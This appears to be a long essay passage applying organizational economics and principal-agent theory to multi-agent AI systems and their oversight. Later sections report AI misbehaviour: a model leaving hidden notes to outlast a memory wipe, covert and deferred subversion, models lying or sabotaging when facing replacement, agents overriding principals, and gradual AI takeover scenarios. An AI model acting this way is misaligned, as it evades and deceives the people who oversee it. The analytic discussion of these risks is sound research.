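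Weber thought a mature bureaucracy was almost indestructible, because the public could not easily do without it and each official was a cog in a machine that usually only the people at the top could start or stop. He also saw that it would serve anyone who controlled it, so an occupying army could keep a conquered country's administration running by replacing only the most senior officials. A bureaucracy's files and rules preserve much knowledge about how to pursue an aim, but new leaders can often use that knowledge to pursue a different one.

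Much of what an organization knows is not in its files. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter used the word *routine* for a repeated pattern of work that continues as the people who perform it change. They argued that firms remember largely by doing. Each member needs to know only her own part and recognize the signals that call for it. At the water agency, repair crews might always tell the planners when they find corrosive soil, though no manual requires it. New crew members learn the habit from the others, and it may disappear if the crews stop doing repairs for a few years.

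Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. Departments that once fought over budgets or duties settle into an arrangement, then avoid changing it because that might reopen the conflict. So a routine can last long after it has stopped serving the aim it was designed for.

AI systems have close counterparts to Weber's files, such as standing instructions, task lists and stored notes. Each cycle of Cursor's coding system starts fresh, so continuity must come largely from the code and the written instructions. Unwritten routines are harder to match, because a worker that ends after one task cannot teach its successor. The nearest equivalent is a habit that a model acquires in training. Lan and colleagues' model, for example, apparently learned to organize its own work.

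A proposal on an AI safety forum would use Weber's bureaucracy as a design for controlling AI agents. Each "machine official" would train for one post and have authority only over that post's tasks. Higher authorities would promote agents that had performed well, and the structure would keep working whichever agents filled the posts. Its author had in mind many narrow systems that improve gradually. When a commenter asked about a single system far more intelligent than people, he conceded that the contributions he could clearly see were arguments already made elsewhere.

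The same commenter offered Robert Moses as a test for systems meant to control powerful AI. Moses rose through New York's public authorities and used his mastery of their procedures to build what he wanted, which helped some residents and harmed others. Real bureaucracies did not restrain him, but a control system for powerful AI should at least be able to restrain someone like him.

Another commenter worried that bureaucracies add rules more readily than they repeal them, until nobody can change anything. Whether AI could manage this better depends on how the rules interact. With 100 rules, checking each one alone takes 100 checks, and checking every pair takes 4,950, which a computer could still do easily. But if any combination of rules might cause trouble, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to check, and faster workers would hardly help. People usually escape this problem by letting a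 new firm or government replace the old one. The commenter feared an AI bureaucracy so powerful that nobody could ever replace it.

These objections seem right about the proposal's limits. Clearly defined posts and good records make agents easier to supervise, but Weber's own account implies that they will serve whatever aim the people at the top choose.

They also make the aim harder to find. An inspector who reads the orchestrator's instructions might find this year's replacement quota but not the reason for it, which lies in a calculation from thirty years ago. Written aims can mislead too. Some AI forecasters suggest that firms with a high-minded mission often use it to rule out options that plainly conflict with it, then choose the most profitable of the rest. Someone who read only the mission statement would learn little about what such a firm pursues.

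### Aims that no member holds

Intel's exit from memory chips shows how a firm can change direction before its leaders decide to. Intel began by making semiconductor memory, and its most important product was the DRAM, a chip that holds a computer's working data. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Japanese firms that were better at large-scale manufacturing took most of the market. Intel also made microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. It had first developed them for a Japanese calculator company.

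The management scholar Robert Burgelman studied what happened next, partly with Andy Grove, who helped lead Intel through it. Intel had a rule that scarce factory capacity went first to the product with the highest margin per wafer. A wafer is the silicon disc on which chips are made, and the margin is a product's price minus the cost of making it.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 wafers a month and earns more from a wafer of microprocessors than from a wafer of memory, so its planners fill microprocessor orders first. In the first year, customers want 300 wafers of microprocessors a month, which leaves 700 for memory. Microprocessor orders rise to 500 wafers a month in the second year and 800 in the third. Memory's share of production falls from 70% to 20% without anyone deciding to leave the memory business, and the planners need to know only the current orders and margins each month.

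Meanwhile, Intel's leaders went on thinking of it as a memory company, although by about 1982 it was earning more from microprocessors and related chips than from memory. According to *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005), top management still had to decide at the end of 1984 whether to leave memory. *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991) dates the decision to 1985 and adds that Intel had always seen itself as "the DRAM company". Many top managers kept that view even when Intel's share of the DRAM market was down to 2% or 3% (Stanford GSB, 1996).

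Intel's research spending followed the official strategy for longer than its factory production did. The memory group kept a large budget because it led the firm in making circuits smaller. Grove later told Selling Power (2010), a magazine for sales managers, that Intel's strategic planners wrote plans that had no bearing on what the firm did, while its production planners were already doing what the business required.

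The case is easy to overstate. The allocation rule was short-sighted, since it compared current margins, and it worked out well for Intel largely because IBM had chosen an Intel microprocessor for its personal computer. The rule was also not enough by itself, because only top management could close the memory business. In Burgelman and Grove's analysis, as Stanford GSB reports it, such a system moves resources toward what is profitable and makes managers justify giving up profits for "strategic reasons", but it still needs leaders who recognize what is happening.

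Grove then put nearly the whole firm behind microprocessors for personal computers, so the long-term aim now lay with him as leader. This focus brought large profits but made it harder for other ideas to survive. Concern about margins apparently also contributed to Intel's later refusal to make the processor for Apple's first iPhone, so a rule that once led a firm to the right market may later keep it out of another.

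At Intel, the production planners at least agreed with the allocations they made. A group can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. In the standard example, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager devised, three judges decide a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* sets out the judges' views as follows.

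| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. The philosopher Christian List explains in *Paradoxes* that the court can avoid this in two ways. If it votes only on liability, the defendant wins. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion that follows from them, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think she should win. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit showed that the problem extends far beyond courts, and Pettit named it the *discursive dilemma*.

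With three premises, a group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a water agency's three-member board will start a project only if it is necessary, affordable and legal. One member thinks it is unnecessary, another that it is unaffordable, and the third that it is illegal, but each accepts the other two premises. All three therefore oppose the project, but each premise passes two to one, so the board will approve the project if it votes on the premises separately.

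A better voting rule cannot fix this. Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for questions connected like those in the court case, four modest requirements cannot all hold unless one person decides everything. The group must accept whatever consistent views each member holds, give complete and consistent answers, settle each question only by the members' views on that question, and adopt any answer they all share. A group that votes on premises gives up settling each question separately, so nobody can predict its conclusion by asking members what they think of the conclusion.

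An orchestrator could create the same situation by accident. Suppose it will delete an old database only if a backup is complete and no program still uses the data. It asks three workers to check both conditions and takes a majority vote on each. If their answers follow the pattern in the table, it deletes the database even though two of the three workers believe deleting it is unsafe.

List (2021) argues that corporations, courts and states can act as goal-directed agents in their own right, and compares them with AI systems. The discursive dilemma supports part of this claim, since it shows that a group's view can differ from the views of nearly everyone in it. To hold a long-term aim, the group must also treat its earlier conclusions as binding. If a board agrees in January that a project is necessary, in June that it is affordable and in September that it is legal, a rule against reopening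 old decisions will commit it to the project in December. The minutes and the rule together then hold the aim, even if no member ever supported it.

Pressure from outside the organization can have a similar effect. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes firms as learning at two levels. Managers plan quickly and in detail, but they may pursue the wrong things. The market tests their choices slowly and crudely, but a firm that loses money for long enough goes bankrupt whatever its managers think. The surviving firms may share practices that help a firm last, even if nobody adopted them for that reason.

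A firm makes millions or billions of decisions, but whether it survives or goes bankrupt provides, in effect, only one bit of information about all of them. A bankrupt firm might have failed because of its accountant, its location or a war. Only a comparison of many firms could show which decisions tended to help.

Branwen also notes that this process is much weaker than biological evolution, which needs variation, selection and replication. Firms vary and some fail, but a successful firm cannot reliably copy itself. Its new divisions often turn out quite different, and the firm may lose its old strengths as it grows. If firms did evolve, Branwen argues, descendants of one superb company would by now dominate every industry. Nelson and Winter's theory allows for somewhat more evolution, since a profitable firm can spread its routines through an industry by expanding, without founding copies.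 Even so, the market probably does more to explain why badly run firms disappear than why any particular firm has the plans it does.

Selection could have a stronger effect on AI organizations than on human ones. Branwen notes that people can copy a good algorithm indefinitely without losing performance. An operator could run many versions of an orchestrator, keep those that retain customers, and copy the best. Some survivors might retain customers by making themselves hard to replace. That tendency need not appear in any orchestrator's instructions and might be hard to find in any one worker.

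### Whether the long horizon has to be somewhere

Some AI safety researchers doubt that short-sighted parts can produce far-sighted results. In an online discussion, a commenter reconstructed Eliezer Yudkowsky's view on this question. On this reading, if a system's plans reliably bring about distant results that it specifically chose, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. If such a system is built from seemingly short-sighted parts, either one of them is actually far-sighted or the system as a whole reasons about the future, with the parts carrying out the computation. Yudkowsky replied that it certainly did not matter what the computation was running on. Another commenter guessed he would say that the long-term reasoning had only moved to another part of the system, and that this part would be either dangerous or, more likely, not capable enough.

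The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose proposal they were discussing, accepted the conservation law but still thought a myopic model could solve long-term problems. Developers might train it to give the answers HCH would give. The foresight would then come from the imagined tree of people, and the model would have no reason of its own to deceive anyone. A critic objected that a model good enough to copy the foresight would also copy any deception that came with it. Hubinger replied that developers could choose something honest to imitate, though he thought HCH itself was probably not capable enough.

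The water agency fits the law well because the director or the planners reason about the next forty years, even though the surveyor is myopic. The replacement quota also fits if the law covers reasoning that somebody did long ago and left behind as a rule. Intel's move into microprocessors does not fit. The factory planners were not choosing the firm's future, and the leaders who did think about that future spent years trying to keep Intel in the memory-chip business. The law applies only to results that somebody chose. Rules, votes and markets can move an organization a long way toward results that nobody chose, and an inspector who looks only for a far-sighted planner may find nothing.

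In 1983, an inspector who interviewed Intel's executives could have concluded that it was a memory company. She would have learned more from how the factory allocated wafers among products. Similarly, an inspector of an AI organization would examine how it divides computing capacity among tasks, how it combines its workers' answers, and which earlier versions its operator discarded, as well as what its orchestrator intends.

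An operator could also test where the aim is held by giving the same files, rules and workers to an orchestrator with a different goal, which nobody could have done at Intel. If the system's direction changed, the old orchestrator probably held most of the aim. If the direction stayed the same, she could clear the stored notes and try again, then change the rules for combining answers. A short trial might still miss an influence that builds up over years, as the influence of Intel's allocation rule did.

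## How members with short horizons are given reasons to serve long-term ends

The water agency may keep its forty-year aim in a plan, a quota or its director's head, but the aim will suffer if the surveyor marks the pipes' locations carelessly. She will be paid long before anyone digs up the street. Economists have studied several ways to give her a reason to be careful. The agency can pay her for results, hold back part of her pay until later, or count on her wanting more work. The last two work only if she will still be around later, so they won't work on an AI worker that ends after one task.

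### Paying for results

In the basic model, the principal cannot see the agent's effort. Suppose the agency hires a contractor to find leaks. The water he saves, x = e + ε, is the sum of his effort, e, and luck, ε, which averages zero and has variance v. The agency sees only x, and pays him a fixed sum s plus a share b of x, or s + bx. Effort costs him ce²/2, where a larger c means the cost rises faster as he works harder.

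Each unit of effort earns him b, and the last unit costs him ce, so he works until e = b/c. A larger share makes him work harder but also makes his income depend more on luck. If he dislikes risk, the agency has to pay him extra to take the job. In the version of the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991), this premium is rb²v/2, where r measures his aversion to risk.

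The fixed sum only settles how the two sides divide the gain. The best share makes the total gain as large as possible, which means the value of the effort minus its cost and the risk premium:

e − ce²/2 − rb²v/2

Substituting e = b/c turns this into b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²v/2. It is largest when 1/c − b/c − rbv = 0, so the best share is

b = 1/(1 + rcv)

If r = 2, c = 1 and v = 0.5, then b = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The table compares a contract with this share to two simpler contracts, a fixed wage and one that gives the contractor the full value of what he saves.

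| Share b | Effort | Value of effort minus its cost | Risk premium | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the agency could see his effort, it would pay him a fixed sum for working at e = 1, and the total gain would be 0.5. Because his effort is hidden, the total gain is only half that, even though the agency has chosen the best contract of this kind and the contractor has kept to it.

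The formula also suggests why organizations seldom pay people for very distant results. Whether a pipe lasts forty years depends on the weather, the traffic and many other people's repairs, so v would be very large for any one person's contribution. A bonus for the surveyor based on the pipes' condition in forty years would depend mostly on luck. The agency would do better to pay her for something it can observe soon, such as the number of streets she maps.

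### When pay covers only part of a job

Paying a worker for each street she finishes might make her hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom took up this problem because the basic model didn't explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their employees would respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

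Teachers who are paid according to their students' test scores, for example, might work harder at teaching the basic skills in the tests but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some may also cheat. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a geography teacher giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

The argument is clearest when the unmeasured task is essential. Suppose the surveyor is willing to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how she divides them between mapping streets and checking the depth and material of the pipes. The agency can count the streets she covers but cannot measure her checking. The value of her day is the hours spent mapping multiplied by the hours spent checking, so an unchecked map is worthless. On a fixed wage she follows the agency's request to spend five hours on each, and the day is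 worth 25. If the agency adds even a small bonus per street, an hour of mapping earns her more than an hour of checking, so she spends all ten hours mapping and the day is worth nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. When the unmeasured task is essential and the agent can move effort freely between tasks, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the agent does not mind risk. The proof assumes the agent is willing to do some work without a bonus, which they think is realistic because many people enjoy work up to a point.

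In less extreme cases, some bonus is still worthwhile, but it should be smaller. Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, the worker does some of the unmeasured one unpaid, and effort on either task raises the marginal cost of the other by half as much as it raises its own. With the same numbers as before, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives these shares for the measured task:

| | The measured task stands alone | An unmeasured task competes with it |
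|---|---|---|
| Agent dislikes risk (r = 2) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Agent does not mind risk (r = 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bottom row, which assumes no risk aversion, matters most for AI. In that case, the principal should pay the full value of a task that stands alone, but only half of it when an unmeasured task competes for the same effort. If the tasks helped each other, so that mapping a street carefully made it easier to check the pipes, the best share to pay would be higher.

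An employer who cannot measure an important task can also forbid activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do personal business at work than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. The employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong bonuses and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

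Ownership is the only one of these options that directly lengthens a member's horizon. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote their paper, fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchise owner kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant usually had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this contrast to the difficulty of measuring the value of the business itself. A franchise owner loses money if the restaurant declines, so the contract can safely include strong short-term incentives that might lead a manager to run the restaurant down.

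### Wells Fargo and the pressure on managers

The American bank Wells Fargo set branch employees targets for the number of accounts and other products they sold, and paid bonuses for meeting them. It wanted customers to do more of their business with the bank in the long term, but accounts counted toward the targets whether or not anyone used them. The bank paid too little attention to the part of the job it wasn't measuring.

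In September 2016 the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets and earn bonuses. The bank's own analysis, which the bureau cited, counted 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorized. These had brought in only about $2.4 million in fees. The bank had fired roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales practices. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, and admitted that it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic sales goals between 2002 and 2016.

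Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why employees neglected what customers wanted, but many employees also faked the measured result. This hurt the bank more than a shift of effort alone would have, because the false accounts made its strategy look successful. Firing thousands of employees did not solve the problem while the targets stayed in place, because their replacements faced the same pressure.

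Senior managers also had a reason to keep sales figures high, because Wells Fargo regularly told investors how many products its average customer household had. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that this figure included many unused or unauthorized accounts. In 1989 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of why managers might sacrifice a firm's future to impress investors, even when the investors fully understand what the managers are doing.

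In a simplified case, a manager can raise this year's earnings by $1 million by offering customers early discounts, but this will reduce next year's earnings by $1.5 million. Investors cannot see the discounts, but they know that managers in this position usually offer them, so they subtract $1 million from whatever earnings the firm reports. If a manager doesn't offer the discounts, the firm reports $1 million less and investors still subtract $1 million, so its share price reflects earnings $1 million below the true figure.

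If the manager cares equally about the current share price and the firm's real value, he will offer the discounts, because refusing would lower the firm's market value by $1 million and save only $0.5 million in real value. The investors are not fooled, yet the firm still loses $0.5 million. In Stein's model the pressure is often greater than this, since investors treat a change in current earnings as a sign of earnings in later years.

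Short-termism can therefore start at the top of an organization as well as at the bottom. The manager in the example may understand the firm's long-term interest and still act against it, because he answers to people who judge him on this year's figures. An orchestrator could be in a similar position if its operator decided each week whether to replace it.

### Pay and reputation that come later

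Employers can lengthen a member's horizon by promising rewards that arrive later. The economist Edward Lazear used this idea in 1979 to explain why pay often rises with age faster than productivity does. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $60,000 a year throughout her career. Her agency pays her $50,000 a year for the first twenty years and $70,000 for the next twenty. With ten years left, she would lose $100,000 if she were dismissed and had to take a job elsewhere at $60,000. If careless work carries a 5% chance of dismissal, that risk costs her $5,000 on average, so she will avoid careless work unless it is worth more than that to her.

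A contract that defers part of an engineer's pay until late in her career works only if she believes the agency will keep its promise. Once she is fifty, the agency could save money by dismissing her on a pretext, but younger engineers would notice and stop trusting it. That deters the agency only if it expects to need their trust in the future. The engineer's own incentive to work well also weakens as she approaches retirement, unless part of her pension depends on her conduct until the end.

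The surveyor has no such contract, but concern for her career may still give her a reason to work well. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers behave well partly because future employers watch how they perform, and Bengt Holmstrom later turned the idea into a formal model of *career concerns*. In his model, nobody knows at first how able a worker is. Employers judge her ability from her results, so she works hard early on to impress them. As evidence builds up, each new result changes their opinion less, and her incentive fades.

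Career concerns encourage good work only when its quality becomes known soon enough to affect the worker's career. The surveyor has good reason to avoid errors that clients will discover within a year. But if the errors come to light when a crew digs up the street fifteen years later, nobody may remember who drew the map. She then has a reason to make maps that look good to the next client, so a measured task again competes with an unmeasured one.

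### Members whose time in the organization overlaps

All these arrangements weaken when a member is about to leave. If a whole group will disband after a fixed time, cooperation can fail from the start. Nobody has a selfish reason to work in the final year. Everyone knows this, so the threat of losing others' cooperation in the final year can't deter anyone from shirking the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

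An organization that replaces its members gradually can avoid this problem, because some members always have a future there. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that joining a long-lived organization changes the incentives of members who will leave soon, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, describe a version that is easy to work through.

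Suppose an organization has five members who each serve five years, with one joining and one leaving every year. A member who works gives up 3 units of welfare and produces 1 unit for every member, including himself. By custom, everyone works except the member in his fifth year. If anyone else shirks, all of them stop working for good.

As long as the custom holds, four members work, so each of the five receives 4 a year and those who work keep 4 − 3 = 1. The member in his fourth year can work, keep 1 now and receive 4 next year when it is his turn to rest, for a total of 5. If he shirks, he receives 3 this year from the other three workers and nothing afterwards. He therefore works. Earlier members have even more to lose:

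| Year of membership | Total from following the custom | Total from shirking now |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 7 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 |

The member in his fifth year receives 4 if he rests but keeps only 2 if he works, because he receives 5 and gives up 3. No threat can persuade him to work. The others still follow the custom because they expect him to rest and look forward to doing the same in their own fifth year.

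The organization can thus keep producing every year, forever, although none of its members looks more than five years ahead or cares about anyone who comes later. The custom would survive even if the cost of working rose to as much as 4.25. Above 4, a member loses by each year he works, and the newest member is most tempted to shirk because he has the most working years ahead of him.

The result holds only if new members know whether earlier members kept to the custom and everyone believes that the others would stop working after a breach. If they all expect one another to shirk, nobody works, and that outcome is just as stable. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that almost any mutually beneficial arrangement is possible if members live and overlap long enough, but his proof does not show how an organization can reach a good one.

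Experiments with people suggest that this is difficult. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), subjects played a simple game of this kind and wrote down strategies for it, but they failed to use its structure over time. In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), some two-person organizations replaced one member at a time and others replaced both at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to the organization's history, as the theory predicts, but gradual replacement raised cooperation only slightly, if at all. Real organizations probably need training, supervision and shared habits to make such customs work.

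### Workers that exist for one task

Applying these economists' models to AI workers that end after one task is an inference, since none of the economists was writing about such workers, and nobody has yet tested that inference directly.

If each of the five members stayed for only one year, none of them would ever work. Each would lose 3 by working and gain only 1, and neither the promise of a later rest nor the threat of punishment could make up the difference. An AI worker that ends when it returns its result is in the same position. The orchestrator cannot offer it a later reward, and it cannot benefit from a good reputation. An operator may well track how often a model's workers fail and switch to another model if they fail too often, but this gives a worker a reason to do well only if it cares what happens to the model after its task.

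AI workers will not necessarily shirk because their horizons are short. A human surveyor may find checking pipes tedious, but an AI worker need not dislike any part of its task. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that developers can in principle design a reward that leaves an AI agent with no wish to avoid work. Such an agent would not need a pension to keep it working. A problem arises if training gives the agent a preference that conflicts with the task, such as a preference for results that merely look complete. A human employee with the same preference might hold back for fear of being found out next year, but an AI worker that will not be around next year lacks that deterrent.

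An AI agent's trained dispositions therefore have to lead it to serve long-term ends, as deferred pay and reputation lead people to. The agent resembles Kaufman's forest rangers, who followed the manual partly because they had come to identify with the Forest Service, or the surveyor on a fixed wage who divides her day as the agency asks.

"Incentive" also means something different for AI agents. An employer offers pay to a person who already has preferences, whereas a developer uses reward to shape a model's preferences before it receives any task. The orchestrator that later assigns the task usually offers the model nothing in return. Hadfield and Koh describe how hard it can be to predict the effects of this training. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also began to give unrelated harmful advice that nobody had rewarded, such as telling a user with marital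 problems to hire an assassin.

Developers do not have to compensate an AI model for uncertain income, so r is 0 in the bonus formula and the risk premium disappears. For a task that stands alone, the formula then gives b = 1, so developers can reward the full measured result. Noise in the measurements still slows training, but developers can average it out over thousands of attempts, which the water agency cannot do with one surveyor.

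Averaging does not help when the measure leaves something out. In the second table, the best share for an agent that does not mind risk was still only half the full value when an unmeasured task competed with the measured one. A thousand tests of a program's output may reveal nothing about whether other engineers can maintain the program in five years. If developers reward only passing the tests, the model will learn to pass them, and its code may become less clear. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that developers should then weaken the reward for passing tests or also judge clarity, for instance through an overseer's approval, as in *MONA*.

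Their advice on dividing jobs is harder to apply. An orchestrator could have one worker write code and another review its clarity, but if both are copies of a model that developers trained mainly on passing tests, the reviewer will have the same bias as the coder. Different contracts give employees different incentives, but assigning different tasks to copies of a model doesn't change their training, so the developers would have to train the reviewer separately. Restrictions carry over more easily, because tool permissions can block an activity regardless of a worker's biases.

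The inference that later rewards cannot motivate AI workers also depends on the workers caring about nothing beyond the task. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which one of Anthropic's models, expecting testers to wipe its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for its future instances. If a worker had aims beyond its task, an operator might be able to influence it with promises about the future. But the worker would also have a reason to behave well while being watched and pursue its own aims later, which is the danger that using myopic workers was supposed to avoid.

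### How much the theory teaches about AI

The dispute over whether this theory is useful for understanding dangerous AI began with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), in which the economist Robin Hanson responded to a scenario by Paul Christiano. In the scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits, while some learn to seek influence for its own sake. People gradually lose control of society and may eventually lose it altogether. Christiano has also argued that training away AI workers' failures could lengthen their horizons.

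Hanson's reply concerns what he calls *agency rents*, the extra income an agent can earn because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold-mining example to show how these rents can arise. Hard work raises a miner's chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. His employer cannot see how hard he works, so it offers him $100 if he finds gold and nothing if he does not. This raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

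Hard work raises the miner's chance of the bonus by a third, so a bonus of $100 is just enough if working hard costs him about $33. He then earns about $67 on average, which leaves him a rent of about $33 after the cost of his effort. The employer cannot take this back because it cannot charge him when he finds nothing. In the earlier leak contractor example, the agency could set the fixed sum low enough to leave the contractor no rent, but half of the possible gain was still lost because the agency could not observe his effort. Agency loss can therefore occur without rents, so the two need separate arguments.

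Hanson thinks it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of what agents do. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people might lose twice as much through imperfect delegation and still be far better off. Christiano's scenario seemed to him to require losses that grow fast enough to outweigh all the benefits. Research on agency has found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but according to Hanson it has not found that smarter agents make it harder. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and those agents' rents usually turn out to be modest.

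He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. He suspects that the child does better with more capable advisers, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse. Anyone who claims that AI is radically different should therefore have to show why.

When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in 2020, Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually high rents. AI agents might earn ordinary rents for years, accumulate wealth and influence, and only later use them against people. If a gardener buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the harm is enormous, but economists would not count it as an agency rent. They use the theory to study how much an agent can extract from a job, not what it does with the proceeds.

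Carlier and Davidson's second point concerns accidents in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so they cannot be used to show that unforeseen actions are unlikely. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two. The agents in the standard models may be perfectly rational, but so are the principals who design their contracts. That weakens Hanson's inference from modest rents, and his child ruler is a better analogy for AI than most of the models.

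Carlier and Davidson add that results in this field depend heavily on details, so a finding about one kind of contract may not hold for another. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, which may not be possible against a very powerful AI system. They still think new models could help estimate the rents AI agents will be able to extract, since complex tasks and poor monitoring would raise those rents while competition between easily copied agents would lower them.

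Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it made agency problems much worse. He also objected that one can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. His point about the burden of argument is reasonable, but the absence of a result about smarter agents is weak evidence of safety when hardly anyone has studied weak principals.

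Another participant argued that enforcement was a smaller problem than it seemed, because people will mostly give AI systems tasks by setting their motivations, not by signing contracts with them. The difficulty then is getting the motivations right. Hadfield and Koh compare this to what economists call an *incomplete contract*. Developers can't specify everything they want in a reward, just as the parties to a contract can't specify what each should do in every possible situation. Hadfield and Koh write that even though AI agents are built to optimize, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

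*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission and whether it may hire other agents. A human employee would fill many of these gaps by drawing on common norms and a wish to keep the job. Hadfield and Koh use the term *relational contracts* for informal agreements like this, which hold because both sides value their future dealings. They ask whether developers could build something similar for AI agents, using records of past conduct or some form of money, and whether agents could learn the norms themselves. Only the norms could help with an agent that exists for a single task, because it has no future dealings to value.

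Rauba and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to systems in which one AI model delegates to others. The supervising model is the principal, and each sub-agent is an agent with private information. The information is private because a sub-agent has its own context window, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and it may reveal little of its reasoning. A supervisor that tried to read everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

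They then distinguish two problems familiar from economics. In *moral hazard*, the agent does something harmful that the principal cannot see, like an employee who shirks after being hired. In *adverse selection*, the agent hides what kind of agent it is, like the seller of a faulty used car. They argue that AI researchers have given these problems new names. "Covert subversion", in which a model works against its instructions now, is moral hazard, and "deferred subversion", in which it behaves well to gain trust that it can abuse later, is adverse selection.

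Private information does little harm if the sub-agents share the supervisor's goal, so the risk depends largely on how often their goals differ. Rauba and colleagues rely largely on experiments in which models lied or sabotaged their instructions, often in simulated situations where they faced replacement or had a conflicting goal. These experiments show that conflict is possible, but not how common it is among sub-agents with ordinary tasks. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, on a more ordinary task, a simple online shopping exercise. One of the two researchers reported in a comment under Hanson's essay that the models had overridden their principal's wishes.

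Rauba and colleagues propose reducing agency loss with rules that limit what agents can do and rules that reward or penalize what they do. They suggest adapting reputation systems, credit scores, screening, audits and tournaments between agents. Limits, screening and audits can work on an agent that exists for one task. Reputation and credit scores work only on an agent that cares about its future, and only such an agent has a reason for deferred subversion.

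## How managers check work, and what is lost between levels

An audit takes time. The water agency's head of surveys can direct seven surveyors, read their maps and occasionally visit a street. With seventy, she could do little more than count the maps as they arrived. A manager's *span of control* is the number of subordinates she directs. Nobody can direct very many people well, so a large organization needs managers who direct other managers. Each layer, from the top planner down to the people who do the work, is a *level*. More levels keep each manager's span small, but instructions and reports then pass through more people.

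### How much of an intention survives

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that what gets lost between levels limits how large a firm can grow. In his model, a subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions. If *a* is the same at every step and nobody restores what an earlier step lost, the share that survives from the top to the bottom of an organization with *n* levels is *aⁿ⁻¹*, and the rest is *control loss*.

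Suppose a firm has five levels and every manager directs seven people. The leader directs 7 managers, who direct 49 more, who direct 343, who direct 2,401 workers. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above it intends, the workers carry out 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of what the leader intended.

Adding a level multiplies the useful work by 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 but multiplies the wage bill by about 7, so at some size growth stops paying. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the leader wanted would produce twice her wage after the cost of materials, and each manager earns 1.5 times as much as the people directly below. Williamson's formula then gives these results, with profit measured in workers' wages:

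| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Share of the intention that survives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 81% | 18 |
| 4 | 343 | 73% | 64 |
| 5 | 2,401 | 66% | 96 |
| 6 | 16,807 | 59% | −1,540 |

Williamson took his evidence for the loss from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one series, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl ended up as a recognizable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, though participants often believed they had kept everything important. Later experiments confirm that longer chains produce more errors, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015).

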